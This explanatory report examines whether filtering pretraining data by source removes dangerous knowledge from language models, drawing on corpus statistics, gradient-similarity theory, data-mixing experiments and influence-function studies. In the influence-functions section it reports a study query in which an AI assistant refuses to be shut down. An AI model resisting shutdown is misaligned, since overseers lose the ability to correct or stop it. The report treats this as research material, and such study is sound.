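# Does Filtering Pretraining Data by Source Remove What Models Learn from It?

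## What does it mean to filter training data by source?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers who don't want a model to know something, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, can try to leave the relevant text out of that corpus. One way to do this is source filtering, which removes text based on where it came from (a website, publisher, database, date range or catalogue label). Content filtering instead judges each item by what it says.

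Both rest on the hope that a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless someone teaches it later or supplies it in the prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, states this as fact. The claim may well be right, but dropping a source does not by itself remove the information, because other text may contain it.

### What a pretraining corpus contains

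Current corpora contain trillions of tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these snapshots are partial. The crawler starts from a list of addresses that volunteers first assembled in 2008, and the snapshots over-represent wikis, news sites, blogs and other sites where users write the content. Developers then add books, code, academic papers and text that they buy or commission.

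Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact breakdown of the training data for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35% came from English web pages, 35% from code, 24% from science and mathematics, and 5% from web pages in other languages. Only 13.7 trillion tokens were distinct, because Reflection repeated some material, including most of the code and science. The web portion began as 245 billion raw pages, and 97 billion remained after Reflection deleted exact duplicates. This duplication matters for source filtering because a developer who blocks a text at one address may still collect a copy from another.

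The largest companies disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens". The sources it lists include Common Crawl, partner data, user interactions and synthetic text from OpenAI's earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, includes Common Crawl and text from physical documents the company acquired.

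A source filter depends on what Ziems and colleagues call data provenance, the record of a dataset's origins, history and transformations. For a crawled page, this record includes at least a web address. The record for synthetic text is less complete, because it may identify the model that generated the text but not the documents that model learned from.

### Four ways to decide what to leave out

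The simplest source filter is a blocklist of web domains. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on building a web corpus, describes one. The pipeline looks up each page's domain in a blocklist called UT1 and rejects every match before analyzing any text. This step removed 12,057 documents, which held 0.26% of the tokens. Three more filters searched page addresses for forbidden words and together removed 0.08%. These filters were meant for general cleaning. A filter meant to remove a particular field of knowledge could take out far more.

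Keyword filters search a document's text rather than its web address. C4, an early public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, was filtered with both domain blocklists and dictionaries of toxic words. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tried a more specialised filter, which scored each document by the density of names associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering with such a list is fast, but it has trouble distinguishing instructions from a history of arms control that mentions the same substances.

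A document classifier is a trained model that gives each document a score, and the developer removes every document above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target text but also removes more harmless text. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers. One built on pairs of adjacent words needed orders of magnitude less compute than a small language model fine-tuned for the job. A large model working from a written definition of harm did best on their test documents, but running it over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the small fine-tuned model.

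All of these methods normally keep or drop whole documents, although many documents contain both wanted and unwanted text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier data-cleaning work in which unwanted tokens often appeared in otherwise benign documents, so dropping those documents removed too much good data. Token-level filtering either deletes only the unwanted tokens or leaves them in place but doesn't train the model to predict them.

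The difference in grain has a simple mathematical form. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, treat every data strategy as a choice of probabilities, one for each of the *n* documents in the pool, that govern how often training draws on each. A developer who works by source gives every document in a source the same probability:

*q*ᵢ = *α*ₖ / |*D*ₖ| for each document *i* in source *k*,

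where |*D*ₖ| is the number of documents in the source and *α*ₖ is the source's share of training. The developer now has only *K* shares to set, one per source, in place of *n* probabilities. Source filtering sets one of those shares to zero. This makes the decision manageable for billions of documents, and it also means that the developer cannot keep one document from a source while dropping its neighbour.

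### Why developers and rights holders go by source

Checking an address against a blocklist takes almost no computation, and anyone with the list can do it. A classifier's score is harder to inspect or dispute. Xu and colleagues call rule-based filters in general "cheap and transparent", but note that they capture only surface properties of a document.

Source filtering also spares the developer from judging each text. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists reasons that judgement is difficult: it costs money, filters make errors, the web is massively multilingual, content moderation carries cultural biases, and whether a passage is harmful depends on its context. Filtering by source replaces billions of these judgements with one judgement about the source, but that judgement will be wrong for some of what the source contains.

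Saving computation is a fairly weak argument for filtering by source, because filtering by content can also take little. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, describes a multi-stage content filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Auditability is a stronger argument, since an inspector could check a rule about named databases more easily than a rule about dangerous ideas. This also matters for policy. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that leaving dangerous information out is simple and cheap enough for safety-minded developers to start voluntarily and for regulators to take up as a test case.

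Rights holders have a different reason to want filtering by source. A publisher's claim covers its own pages, and a filter by source can target exactly those pages. Site owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists where crawlers may not go. OpenAI says its crawler is designed to respect these instructions, and that the company also consults the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. Anthropic says its crawler follows robots.txt "where appropriate" and respects paywalls, passwords and CAPTCHAs.

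Filtering by source can satisfy a publisher's copyright request without making the model safer. The publisher wants its pages kept out of the training data, and filtering does that even if the model learns the same facts from another publisher's pages. But a developer who filters out a source to keep the model from learning about weapons has failed if the model learns the same information elsewhere.

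### What developers say they do now

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* states that most frontier laboratories use a basic form of data filtering for safety. The August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers five practices across frontier developers. Two of them, pretraining data filtering and post-training, act on the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives data filtering as an example of a measure meant to keep a model from acquiring harmful knowledge or abilities.

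The companies' own documents give few details about filtering. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, a document released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool for flagging harmful text, to help keep out harmful or sensitive content. In the GPT-5.6 card, it refers to its "rigorous filtering". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification among its methods.

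Neither company's training summary names a source dropped for containing dangerous knowledge, or gives the amount of text any filter removed. Reflection is more candid about the limits of its safety filtering for Beam, which dealt with duplicates, personal data and sexual content. It leaves filters for specific harms to future training.

The source filtering that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed appears to be mostly for copyright and consent. When they give details about filtering for harm, they describe tools that filter by content. Anyone who proposes source filtering as a safety measure has to argue from experiments, because neither company has disclosed a practice that shows how well it works.

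### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of the target text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that is target text.

Take a corpus with 1,000 target documents, meaning documents that contain the knowledge the developer wants to keep out. Of these, 600 sit in one flagged source, which holds 10,000 documents in all. The developer drops the source:

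- Recall is 600 / 1,000, or 60%.
- Precision is 600 / 10,000, or 6%.
- The cut discards 9,400 harmless documents.
- It leaves 400 target documents in the corpus.

Chen and colleagues rate their classifiers by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is 0.11 here. A classifier that caught the same 600 documents with 90% precision would discard only about 67 harmless ones. If the flagged source is a virology journal, the 9,400 discarded harmless documents are mostly ordinary biology rather than a random sample of the corpus. Ordinary biology is the part of the retained domain closest to the target, and the part a useful model most needs.

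Precision is easy to estimate after a source cut, because the developer can check a sample of the discarded documents. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the 400 documents left behind, which the developer can count only by searching the rest of the corpus. Reflection dealt with a smaller version of this problem in testing a detector for garbled pages in scanned documents. Bad pages were so rare that a uniform sample would have contained too few to measure recall. Reflection therefore oversampled suspicious pages and weighted the results to match the full corpus, which gave 92.0% recall and 89.5% precision. A comparable check on a source filter requires judging the content of documents from every other source, even if the developer chose source filtering to avoid judging content.

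Both measures also count documents, but the same fact can appear in more than one document. If the remaining 400 documents repeat every fact in the 600 that were removed, the cut has a recall of 60% but has removed no facts from the corpus.

### Three meanings of "removed"

People who say that filtering removed something from a model can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

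The weakest sense of removal is that the model no longer recites the text. A tester gives the model the opening of a document and checks whether it continues word for word. Publishers and people whose personal data appears online care about this kind of removal. Source filtering should achieve it well if the developer also removes copies at other web addresses. But a model that cannot recite a paper may still be able to explain its findings.

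A stronger meaning is that the model scores no better on the target domain than a model that never saw such knowledge. Such a comparison model seldom exists, so researchers often use the score for blind guessing instead, which is 25% on the four-option questions that Chen and colleagues used. But a model with a good grasp of ordinary chemistry can rule out some wrong answers to a question about chemical weapons, so a score above 25% does not prove that the filter missed target text. A comparison with an unfiltered baseline, the same model trained on the full corpus, shows how much the score fell, but not how far it remains above that of a model that never saw such knowledge.

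In the strongest sense of removal, teaching the model the filtered knowledge takes as much training as teaching a model that never saw it. The measure is how much further training the model needs to match the unfiltered baseline. This matters most when outsiders can download a model and train it themselves. A model could fail every question and still hold enough related structure to recover the knowledge after a little more training, which is a standing worry about unlearning, the attempt to erase knowledge after training. Chen and colleagues left this test of their filtered models to future work. O'Brien reports that the *Deep Ignorance* models improved after further training on 300 million tokens of biorisk documents but stayed well below the unfiltered baseline.

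None of the three covers the case where a user pastes the missing document into the prompt. O'Brien notes that filtering cannot stop a model from using information in the prompt.

### The two assumptions behind source filtering

Filtering out a source removes knowledge in either of the stronger senses only if the knowledge is found mainly in that source and the model learns it mainly from there.

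The first is a claim about the corpus, which a developer could in principle check by searching. It is plausible for a private database with unusual contents but doubtful for a scientific field, because scientific text also appears outside journals. Reflection's topic classifiers assigned 6.9 trillion tokens of its web data to science and engineering, before near-duplicates were removed and with mathematics and code counted separately. Xu and colleagues note that developers treat Pile-CC, the web-crawl portion of a well-known public corpus, as a single source, although it mixes topics, genres and levels of quality.

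The second assumption concerns training, so counting documents cannot test it. Suppose that the 600 documents in the flagged source are dense research papers, while the other 400 are lecture notes and forum answers that state the same facts in plain words. Most of the target documents are in the source, so the first assumption holds by that count. But the model may still have learned the facts mainly from the 400. It may even have needed neither group for some of them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes surprised researchers by gaining knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data.

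People divide data into sources for reasons of ownership, format or convenience. As Xu and colleagues put it, a domain "is not an intrinsic attribute of a data point", and a human taxonomy may not match the distinctions that matter for training the model. Two corpora may look alike to people but affect training differently, or have different names but supply redundant training signals. If an unblocked encyclopedia supplies the same training signals as a journal, blocking the journal will change little.

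## Do models group text by where it came from?

Developers usually discard metadata such as a document's web address, author and date before pretraining, so the model receives only the text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) call this context-free training in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. A model trained this way can group text by source only if texts from the same source have something in common.

### Grouping text by its effect on the weights

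A model keeps no list of the documents it trained on, so we need to define what it means for the model to "group" them. Under one definition, two examples belong together if they move the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in the same direction. For each example *s*, training computes a gradient *g*(*s*), a list with one entry per weight, which gives the direction of change that would increase the model's prediction error on *s* fastest. Training then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

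The usual measure of this is the inner product of the two gradients, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

*k*(*s*, *s*′) = ⟨*g*(*s*), *g*(*s*′)⟩

If training takes one small step of size *η* on example *s*′, the error on another example *s* changes by roughly −*η* *k*(*s*, *s*′). When this inner product is positive, training on *s*′ also improves the model's predictions on *s*. When it is near zero, the predictions on *s* barely change, and when it is negative, they get worse. If *s* is a document that a source filter removed and *s*′ is one that it kept, a large inner product means that the model can learn from *s*′ part of what it would have learned from *s*.

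Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, extend this comparison from single examples to whole domains. They define a domain as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, so two domains can contain the same text in different proportions. Each domain *P* has a mean gradient *ḡ*(*P*), the average of *g*(*s*) over text drawn from it. Their main theorem states that

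‖*ḡ*(*P*₁) − *ḡ*(*P*₂)‖² = MMD²(*P*₁, *P*₂).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a standard distance between two distributions. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are. Here the kernel is the inner product *k*. Expanding the square on the left gives the average of *k* within the first domain, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. Two domains are therefore close if texts from different domains affect the weights about as similarly as texts from the same domain do.

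Imagine a model with only two weights, in which the mean gradient is (3, 1) for a journal, (2, 1) for an encyclopedia and (−1, 2) for a cookery site. The squared distance from the journal's gradient is 1 for the encyclopedia and 17 for the cookery site. The journal's inner product with the encyclopedia is 7, so a small training step on the encyclopedia lowers the error on the journal. Its inner product with the cookery site is −1, so a small step there raises the error slightly. Blocking the journal would therefore leave much of its training signal in the corpus, through the encyclopedia.

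The theorem is modest, because its equation follows from expanding a square and would hold for any other numerical description of the examples. Xu, Sun and colleagues prove it for a simplified Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), in which a linear approximation replaces one step of the calculation. This lets them write each gradient as a linear function of the model's prediction error, but the equation does not depend on the approximation.

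The theorem also does not give the distance between any two real sources. Even a large distance would not prove that they have nothing in common. For example, the mean gradients (3, 1) and (30, 10) are far apart but point in the same direction. The result is still useful for designing a filter because it gives a way to measure how close two sources come to supplying the same training signal.

### What happens to source clusters during training

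Xu, Sun and colleagues also looked at gradients from a real model, a miniature version of the 2019 language model GPT-2, which they trained on a fifth of SlimPajama. SlimPajama is a cleaned public corpus with seven labelled sources: Common Crawl, C4, GitHub, books, Wikipedia, the research-paper archive ArXiv and the question-and-answer network StackExchange. At several points in training, they computed a gradient for each sampled text and plotted the gradients in two dimensions, coloured by source.

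The sources formed separate clusters at first, but the clusters merged into one as training went on. Xu, Sun and colleagues conclude that training makes the model treat the sources more alike, and that the labels people give to domains fit the model less and less.

The early clusters probably reflect surface features of the text. An untrained model has not learned anything yet, but source code and mathematical typesetting already contain very different tokens from a novel.

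The later overlap is harder to interpret. The plots show only the two directions in which the gradients vary most, and clusters that overlap there may be separate in the thousands of dimensions left out. DoGraph, the grouping method that Xu, Sun and colleagues built, provides better evidence. It compresses each gradient to 5,000 dimensions and sorts the results into 11 clusters. It still found structure late in training, and each cluster contained text from several sources.

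The overlap may not mean that the model ignores source, because a gradient reflects what the model still gets wrong. Once a model has learned that StackExchange answers follow a question, or that ArXiv papers have abstracts, those regularities cause few errors and contribute little to the gradient. A model that could identify every source might therefore produce much the same cloud of gradients as a model that could identify none. The plots are better evidence of what the model has left to learn from each source than of what it has already learned.

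DoGraph produced small gains as a training method. With a 300-million-parameter model on SlimPajama, it reached an average accuracy of 37.9% on nine tests, against 36.5% for the best methods that used source labels. However, a method that ignored groups and weighted each example by its error reached 37.2%. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the Pile, DoGraph beat the best source-based method by only 0.4 points, and weighting individual examples did worse than no weighting.

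### Dividing a corpus by subject

Most evidence on whether source is a good way to divide text comes from research on data mixing, which means choosing each domain's share of the training data. Source filtering is the extreme case. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that source is the oldest and still the most common way to define a domain, though they consider it often too coarse. Several research groups have divided the same text by subject or meaning instead and tested whether this produced better models.

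In *SampleMix*, Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025) first measured how much SlimPajama's sources overlap. They left out GitHub, clustered the remaining documents by meaning, and checked which sources each cluster contained. Of the clusters with ArXiv papers, 76.6% also contained Wikipedia text. Nearly all clusters contained text from both Common Crawl and C4. One cluster contained passages about Einstein and relativity from several sources.

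This counts against the assumption that a field of knowledge is found mainly in one source. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the overlap, since a single Wikipedia article is enough for a cluster to count as shared. Two texts on relativity may also share a subject without stating the same facts. For a filter aimed at dangerous knowledge, this matters more than the exaggeration, because an encyclopedia article and a laboratory protocol can easily fall into the same cluster.

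Xi and colleagues then set each document's chance of selection using a quality score and a diversity score. The diversity score favours documents in clusters that are loosely packed and far from other clusters. Selecting by quality alone gave an average accuracy of 45.53%, worse than leaving SlimPajama in its natural proportions (46.13%). Diversity alone gave 47.58%, and the best combination gave 47.77%. Most of the gain therefore came from the diversity score, which depends on how a document's meaning compares with the rest of the corpus.

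Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, keeping the mixing method fixed and changing only the groups. They sorted SlimPajama's 591 million documents into 10,000 clusters by meaning and had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise a sample from each. They merged these clusters into 300, then into 12 topics, including science, health, law and entertainment. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, mixing the data either by its seven sources or by the 12 topics.

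Peng and colleagues compared grouping text by topic with grouping it by source, using two mixing methods. RegMix trains many tiny models on different mixtures and uses their results to predict a good one. Temperature sampling raises the share of small domains by a fixed formula. Both methods did better with topics than with sources. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sources such as C4 containing both useful and less useful topics, so changing C4's share changes the share of both. Science made up only 5.73% of the corpus, and no source label would have isolated it. Raising its share to about a quarter increased average accuracy from 43.49% to 45.06%.

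The advantage could come from having twelve groups instead of seven, as well as from grouping by topic. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check on this. Their method, R&B ("Regroup and Balance"), starts from the gradient definition, under which a grouping is good if exchanging examples between groups would not bring the most useful group closer to the direction needed for training. Finding such groups directly is impractical, so they cluster texts by meaning and assume that similar texts have similar gradients. In one test, they regrouped solutions to mathematics problems from 54 sources into 10 clusters, and the model improved despite the smaller number of groups.

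| Study and model size | Divided by source | Divided by meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 1.3 billion, RegMix | 43.89 (7 sources) | 44.39 (12 topics) | Accuracy, % |
| Peng and colleagues, 1.3 billion, temperature sampling | 43.81 (7 sources) | 44.67 (12 topics) | Accuracy, % |
| Xi and colleagues, 1 billion | 46.40 (best source-based method) | 47.77 (single documents) | Accuracy, % |
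| Xi and colleagues, 8 billion | 53.58 (best source-based method) | 54.86 (single documents) | Accuracy, % |
| Ge and colleagues, 0.5 billion | 0.7517 (54 sources) | 0.7449 (10 clusters) | Error (lower is better) |

The results all agree in direction, but the differences are small. Ge and colleagues found an improvement of less than 1% on the mathematics data. Their other language tests used collections of instructions that came with task categories instead of sources, and regrouping did not always help on those. With an existing mixing method called Skill-It, regrouping raised the error on a large instruction collection from 2.632 to 2.812.

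These experiments support only the limited claim that source is a coarse label for what is useful to learn. They all changed the proportions of ordinary text and scored the models on general tasks such as school science questions and common-sense reasoning. None was an attempt to keep a dangerous subject out of a model.

### Topic and format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used only Common Crawl, so its experiments do not compare dividing text by topic with dividing it by source. It does show why source labels are awkward for web text. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, about 18,500 web domains had more than 1,000 documents each, and another 14.7 million had fewer. The label "Common Crawl" is too broad to reveal much about a page, and a list of individual sites would be too long to review by hand.

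Wettig and colleagues classified each page into one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial, academic writing or question-and-answer forum. Topic and format were almost independent, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that one label carries no information about the other and 1 means that it determines the other. Adjusting the mixture of topics raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 51.6% to 53.7%, adjusting the mixture of formats raised it to 53.4%, and adjusting both raised it to 54.6%.

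Because topic and format are independent, a source filter that drops a virology journal removes only text on that topic in that format. Virology still appears in tutorials, forums and encyclopedia articles, and the journal format still appears in other fields.

Even topic and format together miss a good deal of what makes documents useful for training. Wettig and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefits of two popular filters, which score the quality of individual documents, by copying only the mix of topics and formats that each filter produced. This recovered 84% of the gain for one filter but only 35% for the other. The rest of the gain depended on which documents the filter chose within each topic and format.

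### Training with the source attached

The mixing studies show that other labels can work better than source, but models may still detect source. Separate research suggests that they can make good use of it.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. The model read the domain name but was not trained to predict it. For the last tenth of training they left the names out so the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well.

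Adding the web domain made a difference, which suggests that it carried useful information beyond the text itself. Documents from one site evidently share features that help a model learn from them.

The model also behaved differently depending on which site's address came first. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% after the address of a trivia site. Starting from Wikipedia's address made its text less toxic. The same address also reduced toxicity in a model trained the ordinary way, which is more relevant to source filtering because that model never received source labels. Ordinary web text mentions Wikipedia often enough for a model to associate the name with a style of writing.

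Gao and colleagues then tested what the labels contribute. They replaced each domain name with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page carried the same meaningless code. Average accuracy stayed at 56.7%, so the labels evidently helped by showing which documents belonged together, not by naming the source. Next, they replaced the web domains with two- or three-word topics that another model had written for each document, such as "technology leader biography". Average accuracy was 56.6%, so grouping by topic helped about as much as grouping by source.

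Fan and colleagues reached a different result on topics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on educational web pages with one of three labels in front: the full web address, a quality score, or a topic and format from Wettig and colleagues' scheme. Only the address sped up training. With it, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. That advantage appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without them, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9%, against 46.7% for the ordinary model.

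The studies most likely disagree about topics because their labels differed in how specific they were. Gao and colleagues used a separate phrase written for each document, while Fan and colleagues used a scheme with 576 combinations for the whole web. *Beyond URLs* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, detailed quality scores and domain labels also sped up training, while coarse versions did not. Web addresses may work well mainly because they are very detailed labels. Full addresses also often contain words from a page's title, so they partly identify the topic.

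The size of all these gains is uncertain. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, although they argue that chance variation should be low. When Fan and colleagues tried the same recipe, with labels for the first 90% of training and none for the rest, their model did no better than an ordinary one. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain this.

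### Whether models learn which sources to rely on

A model that distinguishes text by source might also learn more from sources that have proved reliable. If so, removing a reliable source could remove more knowledge than its size suggests, because the model would have learned less from the same facts in less reliable sources.

The evidence that models group text by source is indirect. Gao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and unrelated text. Putting a special token in front of the biographies made the models memorise more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the models recognise a high-quality source, and that web addresses would have a similar effect. But their experiment had only two sources, both artificial, one useful and one not. Real sources differ in usefulness by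 degrees, and ordinary training attaches no token to them.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for their results, but do not know which is right. The model may learn to prioritise text from useful sources, or it may simply organise the corpus better, without estimating which groups are good. The experiment with random codes is compatible with both, because a model could learn from the documents that a certain code tends to accompany accurate text.

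Models trained without source labels may also infer a text's origin. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied this with artificial languages, in which the researchers knew the hidden properties of every document. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from a short stretch of text, perhaps because models trained without labels get more practice at inferring what kind of document they are processing. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that address labels helped only with longer prompts, which give the model more to infer from.

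### Recognising a source and depending on it

Whether a model can recognise a journal matters less for source filtering than whether it could learn the journal's facts from other text. A student may remember which textbook a formula came from and still be able to learn it from another.

Gao and colleagues found that a model's abilities can become tied to source labels. When they labelled all the training text with its web domain and then tested the model without the labels, average accuracy fell to 50.3%, more than five points below ordinary training. Leaving 10% of the text unlabelled, either at the end of training or throughout, removed the loss. The model trained only on labelled text had apparently learned the material but could not use it well without the labels.

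That dependence arose because every training document carried a label. Documents in ordinary pretraining have no such label, so there is less reason for a model to tie a fact to the site it came from. The model may learn a site's style, and even how reliable the site is, but still learn its facts in a form it could also have learned from other text.

A direct test would measure the inner product between gradients from the removed documents and gradients from the retained ones, using the target domain instead of general text. If it stayed close to zero throughout training, there would be little sign of leakage through the retained text. None of the mixing or metadata experiments measured this for a dangerous subject. Influence functions, a family of data attribution methods, build on the same comparison of gradients to estimate which training documents contributed to a particular output.

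## Which documents does data attribution say a model learned from?

With a reliable data attribution method, a developer could find the documents behind a dangerous answer and check whether they came from one source before dropping that source. Influence functions are among the most widely studied attribution methods. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled them up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

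### What an influence score estimates

An influence function estimates how much less likely a model would be to give a certain answer if a developer removed one document from the corpus and trained the model again from scratch. The estimate requires only one trained model, while measuring the change directly would take a new training run for every document.

Training looks for the weights *θ* that give the lowest average error over *N* documents. Now add a small extra weight *ε* to the error on one document *z*. The best weights shift slightly, at a rate of

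d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the error on *z*. *H* is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight. It records the curvature of the average error, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weights move. Multiplying by the gradient of *f*, the log-probability of the answer, turns the shift in weights into an effect on the answer:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

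A positive score means that extra weight on *z* makes the answer more likely. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that removing *z* is equivalent to setting *ε* to −1/*N*. The predicted effect of removal is therefore −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

Without the Hessian, the score would be the plain inner product of two gradients. The Hessian adjusts for how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains each weight. In the earlier example with two weights, the journal's gradient (3, 1) had an inner product of 7 with the encyclopedia's (2, 1) and −1 with the cookery site's (−1, 2). If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, those numbers become 1.6 and 1.7. The encyclopedia loses its lead because most of its inner product with the journal came from the first weight, which hardly moves.

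### A calculation with three documents

In a toy example, a model has a single weight *θ*, from 0 to 1, which sets how strongly it links a town to its country. Documents A and B both state which country the town is in, and the error on each is ½(*θ* − 1)². Document C is about something else, and its error of ½*θ*² pulls the weight toward 0. The average error is lowest at *θ* = 2/3, where its curvature is 1.

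The gradient for A is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so A's influence on *θ* is +1/3. With three documents, the predicted effect of removing A is −1/9. The table compares predictions like this one with what retraining would give.

| Removed | *θ* predicted from the scores | *θ* after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The predictions are in the right direction every time, and for single documents they are roughly the right size. For A and B together, the predicted size is badly wrong, because each score estimates the effect of removing one document while the other stays in the corpus.

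More copies of the fact make this worse. If 99 documents stated it and only C pulled *θ* toward 0, *θ* would be 0.99. The sum of the 99 scores predicts that removing all those documents would lower *θ* by about 0.01, but retraining without them would lower it by 0.99. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns in general that summed document scores do not give the effect of a group. A source filter always removes a group, so low scores for every page of a journal do not show that removing the journal would have little effect on the model.

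### How researchers approximate the Hessian

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers stop earlier, when the curvature can still be negative in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related table, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. They add a small constant to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse.

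They then shrink this table with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer as independent of the others. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals vary independently of the error signals coming back from the output. The layer's curvature then splits into two much smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 16 trillion entries with 17 million. The independence assumption distorts the amount of curvature in each direction, so EK-FAC keeps the directions from the small tables but remeasures the curvature along each one using the model's gradients.

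EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older method that can take thousands of steps per query, and it was far faster. But it still requires a gradient for every document searched, and getting those for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues used each gradient for dozens of queries and searched samples of at least 10 million sequences, each 512 tokens long.

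Grosse and colleagues tested the accuracy of their scores against the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one more document while keeping its weights and other outputs close to where they were. They did not compare the scores with the effect of retraining, which earlier research had found influence functions predict poorly in neural networks. They expect the method to miss larger reorganisations during training. This matters for source filtering, which changes the training data from the first step.

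### Influence in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with the dialogue, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man near death in a desert.

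Grosse and colleagues also translated two of the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences that had influenced the original answers had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence grew with model size.

If larger models learn more from loosely related text, a source filter that works on a small model may work less well on a large one. A developer who tests a blocklist on a small model could therefore be misled, particularly if the list covers only English sites. But the shift towards abstraction was clearest for role-play, mathematics and code. For simple facts, such as which index economists use to measure inflation, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the answer in models of every size.

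Influence was also fairly widely distributed. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Famous quotations were a partial exception, because their top 100 sequences all contained nearly identical passages. These figures count sequences, not websites, so one large site could still supply many of them. Even so, a developer would be unlikely to remove a typical answer by filtering out a handful of pages.

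Within a document, influence varies from token to token. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", one influential text was about Thanksgiving proclamations, and much of its influence came from where the model had to predict Washington's name. Removing that text's source would also discard everything else in the source. Filtering by token therefore seems preferable, but influence scores are a poor guide to which tokens to cut, because each token's gradient reflects the text around it. The token with the highest score may not be the one whose removal would matter most.

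Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had much influence only if the phrase resembling the question came before the phrase resembling the answer. When they reversed the two, influence fell to nearly zero. A page left in the corpus may therefore state a fact but do little to help the model answer a question that presents it in the opposite order. Counting every page that mentions the fact would overstate the leakage for that question.

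### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple mathematics problems. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical answers. The mathematics problems were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, and solving linear equations.

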